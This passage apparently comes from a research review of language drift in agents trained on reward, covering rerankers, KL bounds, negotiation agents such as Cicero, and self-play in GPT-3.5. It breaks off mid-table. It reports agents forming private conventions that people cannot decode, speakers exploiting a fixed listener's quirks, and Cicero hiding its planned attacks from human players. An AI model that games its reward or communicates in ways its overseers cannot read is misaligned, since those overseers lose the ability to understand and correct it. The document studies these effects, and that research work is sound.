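The reranker treats a caption as a bag of words. It can ignore word order because the captioning model has already put the words in order. Its learning problem is also easier, because it chooses once among 20 finished sentences, while a speaker that learns from reward word by word chooses among 2,685 words at every position.

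### Usual captions and useful ones

Lazaridou and colleagues tried two kinds of reranker. The product-of-experts reranker multiplies a learned score by the captioning model's probability for the caption s:

score(s) ∝ f(s | target, distractor) × p(s | target)^λ

The network computes f by merging the two pictures into one list of numbers, comparing it with the caption's list, and applying a softmax across the 20 captions. The exponent λ was 0 or 1. With λ = 0, the captioning model's probabilities drop out of the formula, but they still influence the choice because probable captions are sampled more often.

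The noisy-channel reranker replaces f with an estimate of how a listener would react:

score(s) ∝ p(target | s, both pictures) × p(s | target)

Here the network compares the caption with each picture separately and applies a softmax across the two pictures, so the first factor is the speaker's estimate of the chance that a listener who reads s will pick the target. Linguists have long modelled speakers this way, usually with a listener model built beforehand, but this speaker learns its listener model from reward.

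Suppose the target shows a dog on a sofa, the distractor shows the same dog on a rug, and the captioning model can produce only three captions.

| Caption | Probability under the captioning model | Chance that the listener finds the target | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| a dog is resting | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| a dog on a sofa | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.380 |
| a dog lies across sofa cushions | 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.097 |

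A speaker that sends the most probable caption leaves the listener to guess. Choosing only by the listener's chance of success selects the third caption, while multiplying that chance by the caption's probability selects the second. The second caption is two percentage points less likely to succeed than the third, but four times as probable under the language model. That is often a good trade, since the listener's chances are only estimates and a two-point lead may be a quirk of one network. Even if the listener were certain to understand the third caption, its product would be only 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, compared with 0.38 for the second.

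### At most twenty times as likely

The speaker can send a caption only if it is in the sample. If the captioning model produces a caption with probability p, the chance that it appears at least once among n independent samples is

1 − (1 − p)^n ≤ n p

So no way of choosing among the samples can make a caption more than n times as likely as it was. The KL divergence measures the overall change. It is the average, over the messages the new speaker sends, of the logarithm of how much more likely each has become:

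KL = Σ q(s) ln(q(s) / p(s)) ≤ ln n

Here q is the caption's probability after the choice. For n = 20, the limit is about 3.0 nats (natural-logarithm units). Training the captioning model on reward has no such built-in limit.

In the example, the third caption appears in the sample in 88 per cent of rounds (1 − 0.9^20). Choosing by the listener's chance therefore raises its probability from 0.10 to 0.88, with a KL divergence of 1.76 nats. Choosing by the product raises the second caption's probability from 0.4 to nearly 1, with a divergence of 0.92 nats.

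When the speaker always takes the highest-scoring of n samples, a tighter limit applies. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 2.05 nats for n = 20. Earlier papers had treated this formula as the exact value. Beirami and colleagues show that for a model with two equally likely outputs, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, however many samples one draws, while the formula grows without limit.

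These limits only weakly restrict the rate of odd sentences. If 1 per cent of the captioning model's sentences are ungrammatical and the reranker scores them highest, up to 18 per cent of the messages could be ungrammatical. Common sentences can also disappear. In the example, "a dog is resting" falls from half of all captions to about one message in a million when the speaker chooses by the listener's chance of success. The divergence in the opposite direction grows when common sentences vanish, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives it a limit of n − 1 − ln n, about 16 nats for n = 20.

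The limit is also relative to the distribution the samples come from. For one of their captioning speakers, Lazaridou and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 2.0, which by the usual convention makes unlikely words more likely. If the rerankers' captions came from the same flattened distribution, they could be more than 3.0 nats from the model's ordinary output.

A choice among 20 different captions can also carry up to 4.3 bits of information (log₂ 20), while identifying the target picture in the game takes only one bit. The agents could therefore develop a private convention made up entirely of ordinary captions.

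### The same goal as a KL penalty

Reranking and the KL penalty are closer relatives than they look. Suppose a speaker maximises its average reward r minus β times its KL divergence from the captioning model. As Beirami and colleagues note, the best such speaker sends each sentence with a probability proportional to

p(s) exp(r(s) / β)

If the reward is the logarithm of the listener's chance of finding the target and β = 1, this is exactly the noisy-channel product.

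*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a way to approximate this distribution without training the language model. The speaker draws n samples and picks one at random, with higher-reward sentences more likely to be picked. The KL divergence between the distribution of picked sentences and the ideal distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In the dog example, the ideal speaker would send the three captions with probabilities of 0.34, 0.52 and 0.13, and the listener would succeed in 80 per cent of rounds.

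If fine-tuning with a KL penalty does worse than reranking, the cause may be the training process rather than the objective itself. Noisy updates to a large network may fail to achieve that objective, or the listener may change during training, which changes the reward.

### What people understood

Lazaridou and colleagues trained each speaker together with its own listener, then showed the speaker's messages to people. The table gives success on the difficult pairs (α is the supervised weight).

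| Speaker | With its own listener (%) | With people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, no human data | 98 | 50 |
| Captioning, most probable word at each step | 77 | 78 |
| Captioning, most probable of 20 samples | 78 | 77 |
| Reward fine-tuning | 82 | 62 |
| Reward fine-tuning with a KL penalty | 79 | 69 |
| Summed losses, α = 0.1 | 94 | 71 |
| Summed losses, α = 1 | 90 | 69 |
| Product of experts, λ = 0 | 92 | 81 |
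| Product of experts, λ = 1 | 91 | 78 |
| Noisy channel | 83 | 86 |

Summing the supervised and self-play losses, a standard way of interleaving the two, raised the speaker's success with its own listener by 13 to 17 points over ordinary captioning, but lowered its success with people by 7 to 9 points. Choosing a speaker by the listener's score alone would therefore have favored the one that did worse with people.

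The researchers collected 400 human judgements for each speaker. If the judgements are independent, each percentage has a standard error of about two points, and a difference between two speakers has a standard error of about three. The noisy channel's lead of eight points over ordinary captioning is unlikely to be chance, and it is the only one of these rerankers whose advantage the paper marks as significant. The results show no clear difference between the product-of-experts rerankers and captioning. The summed-loss speakers trail the captioning speakers by two to three standard errors, depending on which speakers one compares, but this evidence is slightly weaker than the figures suggest because people judged the two groups in separate sessions.

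The gain came from taking the distractor into account when choosing among the 20 samples. Drawing 20 samples did not help by itself. People did no better with a captioning speaker that also drew 20 but sent the one most probable under its own model.

That also makes the comparison with fine-tuning somewhat unfair. The rerankers receive both pictures, while the fine-tuned speaker receives only the target because its pretraining never involved a second picture. The summed-loss speaker appears to share this limit. Some of the rerankers' 78 to 86 per cent must therefore come from the extra information and not from protection against drift. But the extra information can't explain why the speakers that learned from reward fell below the captioning model, which also received only the target.

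### Ordinary English about the wrong thing

To measure drift in the messages, the researchers computed each message's log-probability under two language models. One was trained on English without pictures and is meant to detect structural drift. The other was given the target image and is meant to detect semantic drift. The researchers also counted how many of a message's content words occurred in the human captions. Lower numbers mean more drift on all three measures.

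| Speaker | Log-probability as English | Log-probability given the picture | Words found in human captions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning, most probable word | −8.63 | −7.72 | 73 |
| Reward fine-tuning | −442.00 | −279.55 | 33 |
| Reward fine-tuning with a KL penalty | −11.75 | −10.78 | 70 |
| Summed losses, α = 0.1 | −18.08 | −19.67 | 78 |
| Summed losses, α = 1 | −10.68 | −10.64 | 63 |
| Product of experts, λ = 0 | −10.18 | −8.79 | 71 |
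| Product of experts, λ = 1 | −8.95 | −7.94 | 78 |
| Noisy channel | −10.02 | −8.59 | 76 |

After fine-tuning without a penalty, the speaker no longer wrote natural English. For one picture it wrote "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. With summed losses and α = 0.1, its message for the same picture was "mike is jenny on the the tent". The noisy-channel speaker sent "jenny is wearing a funny hat".

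With α = 1, the summed losses produced sentences almost as ordinary as the noisy channel's (−10.68 against −10.02), yet people succeeded 17 points less often with them. The gaps are larger in the other two columns, so the problem was probably more what the sentences said about the picture than their grammar. Those gaps should be discounted somewhat, because the rerankers' captions come from a model that sees the target and should score well under a similar model almost by construction.

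Semantic drift can still occur when the captioning model is frozen. The product-of-experts speaker with λ = 0 sometimes used "tree" for the ground, as in "the tent is in the tree". The frozen model can't have learned this from the reward, so the reranker was presumably selecting the captioning model's occasional mistakes.

Captions can stay close to ordinary English without helping people find the target. The product-of-experts reranker with λ = 1 stayed closest to the captioning model on both log-probabilities, but people found the target no more often than with plain captioning. The paper doesn't explain why the noisy channel did better. One possible reason is that its scorer has to rate how well a caption fits each picture separately, while the product of experts can link a caption to a pair of pictures in any way that earns reward.

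### Reranking for human listeners elsewhere

The idea predates the 2020 experiment. In *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers* (2016), a speaker chose its utterances by modelling the listener, and people found the target 81 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for existing techniques. If both pictures show an owl in a hat but only the target shows an owl in a tree, "the owl is sitting in the tree" is a better description than "the owl is wearing a hat", though both are true. According to *Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic reasoning* (2020), an exact version of this choice would compare every possible utterance. Sampling a few utterances from an ordinary speaker and reranking them approximates this when a language has too many utterances to list.

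A reranker's usefulness depends on how well its listener model predicts what people will understand. *Reasoning about Fine-grained Attribute Phrases using Reference Games* (2017) found that reranking moved better phrases to the top for human listeners, but the listener networks were more accurate than people on the speakers' phrases. For example, the networks matched "concrete" to a patch of yellowish grass next to a green one, while people tended to find the word unclear. A reranker that relied on such a network could choose "concrete" with high confidence. The study also gave the speaker's own probabilities no weight in reranking because the best weight was close to zero. This agrees with the product-of-experts results, where setting λ to 1 brought no gain with people.

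Large language models can supply both the candidates and the imagined listener. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) uses a party game in which a speaker gives a clue to a number on a scale between two opposites. On a scale from hot (0) to cold (100), "early winter" is a clue for about 75. The researchers weighted possible clues by how well a listener built from the same language model would recover the number. This gave significantly better clues than asking the model directly or asking it to reason step by step first. The same kind of inference did little to improve the models' accuracy as listeners.

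*Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (Wright and Suhr, 2026) is the strongest recent counterexample to keeping the model frozen. Wright and Suhr used REINFORCE to update the parameters of a large vision-language model, with rewards from a second model that had learned from eye-tracking data to predict where a person looks after each word. People found the target 75.2 per cent of the time before training and up to 80.0 per cent after it, while the average description shrank from 15.4 words to as few as 4.0. Rewards from a listener that didn't predict gaze raised success further, to as much as 86 per cent, but the descriptions grew to an average of 24.4 words.

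Reward fine-tuning therefore doesn't always stop people from understanding a speaker. These speakers started from a much stronger model. Their gaze-predicting listener had learned from people and did not adapt to the speakers, whereas the listener in the experiment by Lazaridou and colleagues was learning at the same time as the speaker.

### Simulating the rest of a conversation

In a negotiation, one can't score a message from the message alone, because its value depends on what follows. The rollouts that Lewis and colleagues used with their bargaining agents deal with this by simulating the rest of the conversation. Before each turn, the agent does the following:

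1. It samples 10 candidate messages from its language model.
2. For each candidate, it simulates five continuations to the end of the negotiation. The same model writes both sides, as it learned to do from human dialogues.
3. It works out the most likely deal at the end of each continuation, and multiplies the points it would earn by the model's probability for that deal.
4. It averages the five results and sends the candidate with the highest average.

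The multiplication in the third step accounts for possible misunderstandings, since both players score zero if they enter different deals. For example, a continuation with 8 points at stake and a probability of 0.75 counts as 6.

Imitation biases an agent toward accepting offers, and rollouts correct this. There are only a few ways to accept an offer but many ways to word a counter-offer, so any single acceptance tends to be more probable than any single counter-offer, even when a counter-offer would earn more. In negotiations with people, rollouts raised the supervised agent's average score.

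Sampling from a language model and choosing by reward requires no extra training, and the earlier argument about sampling applies to every turn. With 10 candidates, each message adds at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats, of divergence from the language model, so five messages could diverge by up to 11.5 nats. Choosing by points also moved the agent away from what people would say. When Lewis and colleagues had the agents rank 2,083 human messages, the one a person had actually sent ranked 522nd on average for the supervised agent and 844th with rollouts. As with perplexity, this may partly reflect different bargaining choices.

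The method depends on the simulated partner, which gives in more easily than people do. An average of five continuations is also only a rough estimate.

### Deciding what to say before wording it

Another way to protect the wording is to use reward only to train the choice of strategy. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a bargaining agent with three parts. The first is a set of rules that translates each incoming message into a coarse act, such as "propose, price = 150". The second is a network that chooses the next act. The third finds human messages that performed the same act in a similar context and fills in the agent's own price. Reward trains only the network, which chooses among fewer than ten kinds of act.

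The researchers compared this agent with one that learned to produce words directly. Both agents bargained with people in two games, one over how to divide the books, hats and balls from the previous section and the other over the sale of goods advertised on Craigslist. After each conversation, people rated from 1 to 5 how well their partner had shown reasonable human behaviour. The reward in the table is the agent's own gain.

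| Agent | Craigslist rating | Craigslist deals (%) | Books, hats and balls rating | Books, hats and balls deals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.3 | 91 | 4.6 | 78 |
| Supervised, words | 3.0 | 75 | 3.8 | 70 |
| Supervised, acts | 3.3 | 84 | 3.2 | 67 |
| Reward, words | 1.7 | 31 | 1.7 | 33 |
| Reward, acts | 2.8 | 22 | 2.8 | 38 |
| Supervised acts with hand-written rules | 3.6 | 75 | 4.2 | 72 |

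Reward training made the word-level agent repetitive and less human-like. On Craigslist, three sentences made up 81.6 per cent of its output. In the other game, word-level agents tended to repeat a line such as "i need the ball". The act-level agent lost much less of its human-likeness under the same reward.

Lewis and colleagues left open whether a fixed partner is enough to keep an agent's conversation natural without supervised updates. When He and colleagues used the earlier code for the books, hats and balls without those updates, the word-level agent's rating fell from 3.8 to 1.7, so a fixed partner wasn't enough in this case. The rating covers behaviour as a whole, though, so part of the fall may be due to stubbornness rather than bad English.

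Protecting the wording did not improve the strategy. The act-level agent reached a deal in only 22 per cent of its Craigslist negotiations because, like the agents that Lewis and colleagues trained, it had learned to insist on its offer. The supervised version with a few hand-written rules, such as making small concessions, reached a deal in 75 per cent.

Cicero, an agent for the board game Diplomacy, separates strategy from wording on a much larger scale. Seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time, so a plan that an ally misunderstands can fail. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, trained a language model with 2.7 billion parameters on messages from 40,408 human games. They labelled each message with the moves it seemed to be about, so the model learned to write messages that suit a given plan.

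During a game, a planner chooses the moves and passes them to the language model as the plan. Self-play trained the planner's estimates of how good a position is, with a KL penalty for moving unlike a person. It didn't train the wording, and the agents didn't talk during self-play, because simulating the conversations would have required an enormous amount of computation.

Giving the language model a plan improved the messages. Experts judged messages for 126 game situations and found 93 per cent consistent with the agent's plan, compared with 83 per cent when the model saw the state of the game but no plan.

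Cicero then filters its candidate messages, the step in which it most resembles a reranker. One set of filters caught 83 per cent of nonsense messages in a small test. Another filter removes messages that make the planned moves seem less likely. A third estimates how each message would change the other players' behaviour, and drops those that would hurt Cicero, for example by revealing an attack. Experts preferred messages that passed this third filter to those that failed it 62 per cent of the time, modestly above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

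Over 40 games in an online league, Cicero averaged 25.8 per cent of the score, against 12.4 per cent for its 82 human opponents. The opponents weren't told which player was an AI, and no message during the games suggested that anyone had noticed. Some of Cicero's messages still contradicted its plans or misread the board, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that negotiation rounds of only five minutes helped these mistakes go unnoticed. The result shows that an agent can pursue its own goals in long negotiations using wording learned from people, but not how much separating wording from reward contributed, because no version of Cicero learned its wording from reward.

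### When none of the samples will do

A reranker can only send a sentence that the language model generates. The table shows how the chance of finding a useful caption grows with the number of samples, alongside the limit on divergence.

| Samples | Chance of including a caption with probability 5% | Chance of including a caption with probability 1% | Limit on KL divergence, ln n (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
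| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0 |
| 5 | 23% | 5% | 1.6 |
| 20 | 64% | 18% | 3.0 |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 6.9 |

Twenty samples were enough in the picture game because the captioning model already described the target, and many true descriptions of a scene will distinguish it from another. Lazaridou and colleagues expected poor results from a general language model whose output depends little on the situation, such as GPT-2, because its samples might not fit the task. The reward has no effect on what the model samples, so more reward training can't fix samples that don't fit.

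Drawing more samples helps, but the computation grows in proportion to their number while the benefit tapers off. Beirami and colleagues show that the best of n samples beats a single random sample, as judged by the scorer, at most n/(n + 1) of the time. That limit is 80 per cent for 4 samples, 95 per cent for 20 and 99 per cent for 100. Rollouts need even more computation, since 10 candidates with five continuations each require 50 simulated conversations before every message.

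Some methods need fewer samples. A speaker can choose among short blocks of text as it writes, which Beirami and colleagues say generally gives a similar balance of reward and divergence with a tenth as many samples. Researchers can also train a new model to imitate the chosen sentences, and this model needs only one sample per message. The ln n limit is then no longer guaranteed, because the new model can make mistakes when imitating them.

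## Why can a fluent and accurate message still mislead a person?

A speaker that sends only grammatical, true sentences still has to choose between them, and training on reward can give that choice a meaning that only it and its listener share. "Mike has a hat" was true of both pictures, but Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the speaker and listener had come to treat it as meaning something more, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the target had darker pixels.

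Suppose that in both pictures Mike has a hat and Jenny is sitting. The speaker sends "Mike has a hat" if the target is the brighter picture and "Jenny is sitting" if it is the darker one. A listener that has learned this rule always picks the target, but a person has to guess and is right half the time. Both sentences are good English and true of both pictures, so there is no structural or semantic drift.

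People also form conventions that outsiders miss. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (2025) describes a 1989 experiment by Schober and Clark in which pairs of people matched cards by talking about them. The partners matched the cards almost perfectly. Listeners who heard every word but couldn't join in matched about 80 per cent in the first round and 90 per cent by the fourth. Those who started listening in the third round matched only 68 to 73 per cent. Someone who reads a message between two agents that trained together has likewise missed thousands of earlier rounds.

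### Only human captions to choose from

To isolate pragmatic drift, Lazaridou and colleagues removed the captioning model. The speaker could send only captions that people had written for the target picture, and a product-of-experts reranker learned from reward which one to send. The researchers then used the reward to train more and more of the two agents, including the image networks that turn each picture into a list of numbers. In their main experiments, they had frozen these networks in the rerankers and in the listeners trained with them, partly to limit drift.

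| What the reward could change in the speaker and listener's image processing | Success with its own listener (%) | Success with people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither image network | 88 | 92 |
| The speaker's image network | 92 | 90 |
| Both image networks | 96 | 88 |

As more of the agents learned from reward, they understood each other better, but people understood the speaker less well. In a separate test of 50 rounds, people who could see both pictures chose captions for other people, who then found the target 97 per cent of the time. The captions themselves therefore did not cause the decline in people's understanding.

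The fall from 92 to 88 per cent may be due to chance. If each figure rests on 400 judgements, as in the main comparison, the standard error of the difference is about 2.1 points, and the fall is just under twice that. The eight-point gap in the last row is far too large to be due to chance, but it could have a cause other than a private convention. The image networks had learned from photographs, so further training on cartoons may have helped the agents recognise what the cartoons showed. That would raise the agents' score, though it wouldn't lower the score with people.

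The drift was also mild. Even at 88 per cent, people did better than with a human caption picked at random (81 per cent).

The noisy-channel reranker showed no sign of a private code when it chose among human captions. People found the target 88 per cent of the time, ten percentage points more often than its own listener did. In the same comparison, people found the target 93 per cent of the time with the product-of-experts reranker, although the noisy-channel reranker did better with machine-written captions. The researchers didn't repeat the unfreezing experiment with the noisy channel.

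### Why human examples don't prevent it

People wrote the captions for one picture at a time, without seeing a distractor. The captions therefore show which sentences are true of a picture, but not which of those sentences a person would choose to tell it apart from another picture.

Suppose people wrote two captions equally often for a picture. A speaker that gives each a probability of 0.5 has an average supervised loss of −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If the speaker learns to favour one of them in a particular round, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the loss rises to

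−½ (ln 0.9 + ln 0.1) = 1.20

The supervised loss is the same whether the favoured caption mentions something that only the target shows or follows the private rule about brightness. A KL penalty doesn't distinguish these cases either, because it measures only how far the probabilities have moved. Raising the supervised weight therefore discourages helpful choices as much as choices that follow the private rule.

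Training the listener on human captions doesn't remove the brightness rule either. When people write "Mike has a hat", the target is equally likely to be the brighter or the darker picture, but when the speaker sends it, the target is always the brighter one. If half of the listener's examples of the sentence come from people and half from the speaker, the brighter picture is the target in 75 per cent of them (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1). The human examples make the listener less confident, but its best guess is still the brighter picture.

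Reranking leaves the same gap, because the scorer and the listener both keep learning from reward even though the captioning model is frozen.

### A listener that can't learn the code

A speaker can develop a private convention only with a listener that can adopt it. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore trained a listener in advance on human captions chosen to set the target apart from the distractor, then kept it fixed while they retrained four of their speakers with it. The table gives the success rate on the difficult pairs, in per cent.

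| Speaker | People, after joint training | People, after fixed-listener training | Fixed listener, after joint training | Fixed listener, after fixed-listener training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with a KL penalty | 69 | 75 | 77 | 81 |
| Summed losses, α = 0.1 | 71 | 68 | 71 | 80 |
| Product of experts, λ = 0 | 81 | 86 | 81 | 93 |
| Noisy channel | 86 | 87 | 84 | 88 |

The paper concludes that a reward based on human language helps the weaker speakers. The fine-tuned speaker did improve with people, but the summed-loss speaker did slightly worse. Again assuming 400 judgements per speaker, the changes in human success have standard errors of 2.4 to 3.3 points. The gains of six points for fine-tuning and five for the product of experts are each about 1.9 standard errors, and the other two changes are well within sampling error. The fixed listener may have helped two of the four speakers,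 but the experiment doesn't show that it did. The figures also leave out variation between training runs.

The differences between methods are clearer. After retraining, the product-of-experts speaker led fine-tuning by 11 points and the summed-loss speaker by 18, and both leads are at least four standard errors. Fine-tuning's seven-point lead over summed losses is a little over two standard errors. The one-point difference between the two rerankers is too small to be meaningful.

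A separate problem, visible in the last two columns, is that the fixed listener's score became a less accurate measure of human success once it was used as the reward. Before retraining, it was close to the human score for three of the four speakers. Afterward, it overestimated human success by 12 points for the summed-loss speaker and by 6 or 7 for two others. The summed-loss speaker gained nine points with the fixed listener and nothing with people, so it had probably learned quirks of that network. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) gives the same warning about fixed listeners.

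A more recent experiment shows this kind of exploitation in a much stronger speaker. Wright and Suhr trained some of their speakers with a fixed vision-language model as the listener, and applied a KL penalty. In one version, the listener guessed the target after every word, and the speaker received reward only for the words up to the first correct guess. Its descriptions shrank to an average of two words, and people's success at identifying the target fell from 75.2 per cent before training to 66.8 per cent. Brevity alone doesn't explain the fall, because human descriptions averaged 3.4 words and succeeded 92.5 per cent of the time. With the same reward but a listener that predicted human gaze, descriptions averaged 4.2 words and people succeeded 73.3 per cent of the time. The test used 800 descriptions, each heard by three people, and counted a success when at least two clicked on the target.

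### Which automatic scores tracked human success?

The main comparison by Lazaridou and colleagues includes nine speakers with both human scores and a full set of automatic ones. The middle column below, calculated from their results, shows how closely each measure's ranking of these speakers matches the ranking from the human test. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For each speaker, the researchers also tested whether the messages that people understood scored higher than those they didn't. The last column gives the number of speakers for which the difference was significant.

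| Measure | Rank correlation with human success | Speakers for which it predicted understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Success with own listener | 0.14 | Not reported |
| Success with fixed listener | 0.83 | Not reported |
| Log-probability as English | 0.66 | 3 of 9 |
| Log-probability given the picture | 0.66 | 0 of 9 |
| Words found in human captions | 0.52 | 6 of 9 |
| Three-word sequences found in human captions | 0.71 | 5 of 9 |

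With only nine speakers, a correlation below about 0.7 could be chance, and small differences between the measures mean little. A speaker's success with its own listener barely predicted its success with people. Success with the fixed listener was the best predictor, and the paper reports that it significantly predicted human success overall. None of the four text measures predicted which of the noisy-channel speaker's messages people would understand, although they understood this speaker best.

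Log-probability helped identify the speakers whose English had broken down, but it was a poor guide to which fluent speakers worked best with people. The two best, the noisy channel and the product of experts with λ = 0, produced messages that were less probable as English than those of the other reranker and both captioning speakers.

This limits what we can conclude from studies that report only BLEU or perplexity. In the translation game, a speaker might write "coat" when the French specifies wool and "jacket" otherwise. Both are reasonable translations, so BLEU would hardly change. The listener could learn to mention wool in the German whenever it reads "coat", but an English reader wouldn't know that the word meant wool. A high BLEU score is therefore good evidence that the agents have kept most of their English, but weak evidence that people would understand the messages as the listener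 does. The 22 people in the study by Lu and colleagues judged which English sentence was better, but did not have to act on any of them.

Testing the speaker with a listener it did not train with is a better check, provided that listener learned from people. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) similarly tests language models trained on reward, measuring their drift by how well other models can follow their written reasoning. The paper notes that those other models have probably drifted from human language too, though not all in the same direction.

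Agents trained in a group do not necessarily share a language either. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), ten agents reached 95 per cent success, but when half only spoke and half only listened, the listeners had learned each speaker's separate code. Agents that took both roles came to use their symbols alike. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), which also tested agents rather than people, pairs earned the maximum reward even though the two agents interpreted the signals differently about half the time, and they failed to adapt to a new partner.

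### When people help to form the convention

People normally take a message to mean more than its literal content. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured how much people rely on this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. A hint names a colour or number and points out every matching card in the partner's hand, so it is always true. Using only the hints and visible cards, the researchers calculated how often people's plays should have failed. In games between people, the actual failure rate was 26.2 percentage points lower.

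In an analysis of games between people and three rule-based agents, the expected failure rate for people's plays was 38 to 41 per cent with each agent, based on the literal content of the hints alone. The actual rate was 34.4 per cent with the agent that gave hints without reasoning about intent, and as low as 14.4 per cent with one that did reason about it. Equally truthful hints helped people much less when the partner did not choose them with a purpose in mind.

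One way to keep conventions from becoming private is to let the person help form them. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a speaker for games in which the same four pictures were repeatedly the targets. In simulated games, the speaker sampled four descriptions and learned to prefer the shortest one that a listener understood. The listener had learned from human captions and did not change during the speaker's training.

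The researchers then tested the speaker with 65 people on photographs and 60 on tangrams, which are abstract figures made of simple shapes. After each guess, the person saw the right answer. Over a game, messages about photographs became 41 per cent shorter while success rose by 16 per cent. Messages about tangrams became 29 per cent shorter while success rose by 27 per cent. The speaker began with a fuller description and dropped details later, so the person had seen what the short version stood for. A speaker trained for success alone was more accurate, but its messages grew 7 per cent longer during the game.

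Agents that can form conventions with each other can't always do so with people. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs describe ten tangrams to each other over 50 rounds, swapping roles. The AI player was GPT-5, which adapted only through the conversation record, with no further training. The first experiment tracked changes in accuracy and kept data from 109 people.

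| Pair | First ten rounds (%) | Last ten rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81 | 93 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56 | 99 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54 | About 70 |

People mostly used analogies such as "the ice skater", while the GPT-5 pairs relied heavily on geometry. In a second experiment, telling GPT-5 to write short descriptions that used analogies improved accuracy in the mixed pairs, but these pairs still did much worse than two people. The people didn't read messages from the GPT-5 pairs, so this is not a direct test of pragmatic drift. It does show that two agents can understand each other almost perfectly in ways that work poorly with a person, even without training together on reward.

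Pairs of a person and a model did better with an invented vocabulary. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) taught 45 people made-up words for coloured shapes. Thirty of them then played a referential game in human pairs, and fifteen played with the language model Llama 3 70B. Both kinds of pair learned to communicate reliably, as did pairs of language models. The vocabularies that formed between models had less variety than those that formed between people, and more often had one word for several meanings. The vocabularies of the mixed pairs were closer to the human ones.

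## Do the findings hold for large language models?

The agents in the picture and translation games learned all or most of their English from a modest set of examples. A large language model is trained on far more English before its first round of self-play. Supervised learning therefore comes first by default, and the open questions are whether training on reward will damage the model's English and what prevents it.

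The human data also differs, since pretraining text and chat transcripts are general and may have little in common with the task. In work on mathematics, the expert examples often come from a stronger model rather than from people. Many researchers never return to the examples and instead use a KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) used both methods, adding gradients from pretraining text to reward updates that already included a KL penalty.

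A fluent starting model makes a good reference for a KL penalty because it has few mistakes for the penalty to preserve. However, starting with a fluent model does not guarantee that people will understand the trained one. Some of the large speaker models that Wright and Suhr trained with a KL penalty became harder to understand.

### Bargaining with a copy of itself

*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) returns to the game of dividing books, hats and balls, using GPT-3.5, then the most capable model that the public could fine-tune. Each player's reward is its own points plus λ times its partner's. Setting λ = 0 gives the original game, λ = 1 makes it fully cooperative, and λ = −1 makes it strictly competitive.

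The main experiments used no human dialogues. Each round of training went as follows:

1. Two copies of the model played 500 games, which gave 1,000 records, one from each player's side.
2. The researchers kept the records with above-average scores.
3. They fine-tuned the model to imitate those records, then started the next round with the new model.

This is supervised learning on the model's own successes, so, like a reranker, it can only select from what the model already produces. At the start, the copies reached a deal in 6.8 per cent of games, so at most 68 of the first 1,000 records could have earned any points. If the researchers kept all 68, a model that imitated them perfectly would be about 15 times as likely as before to produce each of those dialogues (1 / 0.068).

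Sixty crowd workers then played 1,175 games with models from different rounds. The table's later scores are the best the paper highlights, and its later deal rates were measured after ten rounds.

| | Cooperative, before | Cooperative, after | Original, before | Original, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with a copy of itself | 0.7 | 12.1 | 0.4 | 5.8 |
| Score with people | 4.6 | 11.6 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
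| Deals with a copy of itself (%) | 6.8 | 91.0 | 6.8 | 96.4 |
| Deals with people (%) | 32.7 | 64.0 | 13.3 | 76.5 |

The sixfold gain with people in the original game is largely due to how badly the model played before training. Untrained GPT-3.5 broke the rules and invented items, whereas GPT-4 scored 4.3 against itself without any training. Self-play mainly taught GPT-3.5 to finish games. Among games with people that ended in a deal, the correlation between rounds of training and score was −0.04, so the deals didn't improve. The model did become more reliable. In the original game, GPT-4, used as a judge, found inconsistencies in 27 per cent of messages before training and 6 per cent after it, and the fall was similar in the cooperative game.

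In the cooperative game, the score with people peaked at 11.6 and began to fall before the tenth round. Perfect play averages 15 points, so a score of 11.6 requires a deal in at least roughly 77 per cent of games. By the tenth round, the agents reached a deal with people in only 64 per cent of games, while two copies of the agent still agreed in 91 per cent. One likely reason is that cooperative dialogues grew much longer during training, and people sometimes failed to read long messages to the end. The agents' English may still have been good, but they had learned to write for a partner that reads every message in full.

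In the original game, by contrast, dialogues became shorter and the number of different words in 500 games fell. The cooperative agents kept and even enlarged their vocabulary, so self-play does not always reduce diversity. Liao and colleagues suggest that cooperative agents gain by sharing all their information, while agents that argue too long tend to end without a deal, so the filter removes those games.

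Strict competition brought little improvement outside self-play. The agents learned to reach deals with copies of themselves, but in preliminary tests they routinely failed to reach deals with people. They also did not improve against GPT-4.

### Starting from 300 human games

Liao and colleagues also tried supervised learning before self-play. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 either on 300 human games from the collection by Lewis and colleagues or on games that GPT-4 had played with itself, and then ran three rounds of self-play. The table gives average scores in games with people.

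| Examples used first | Before self-play | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
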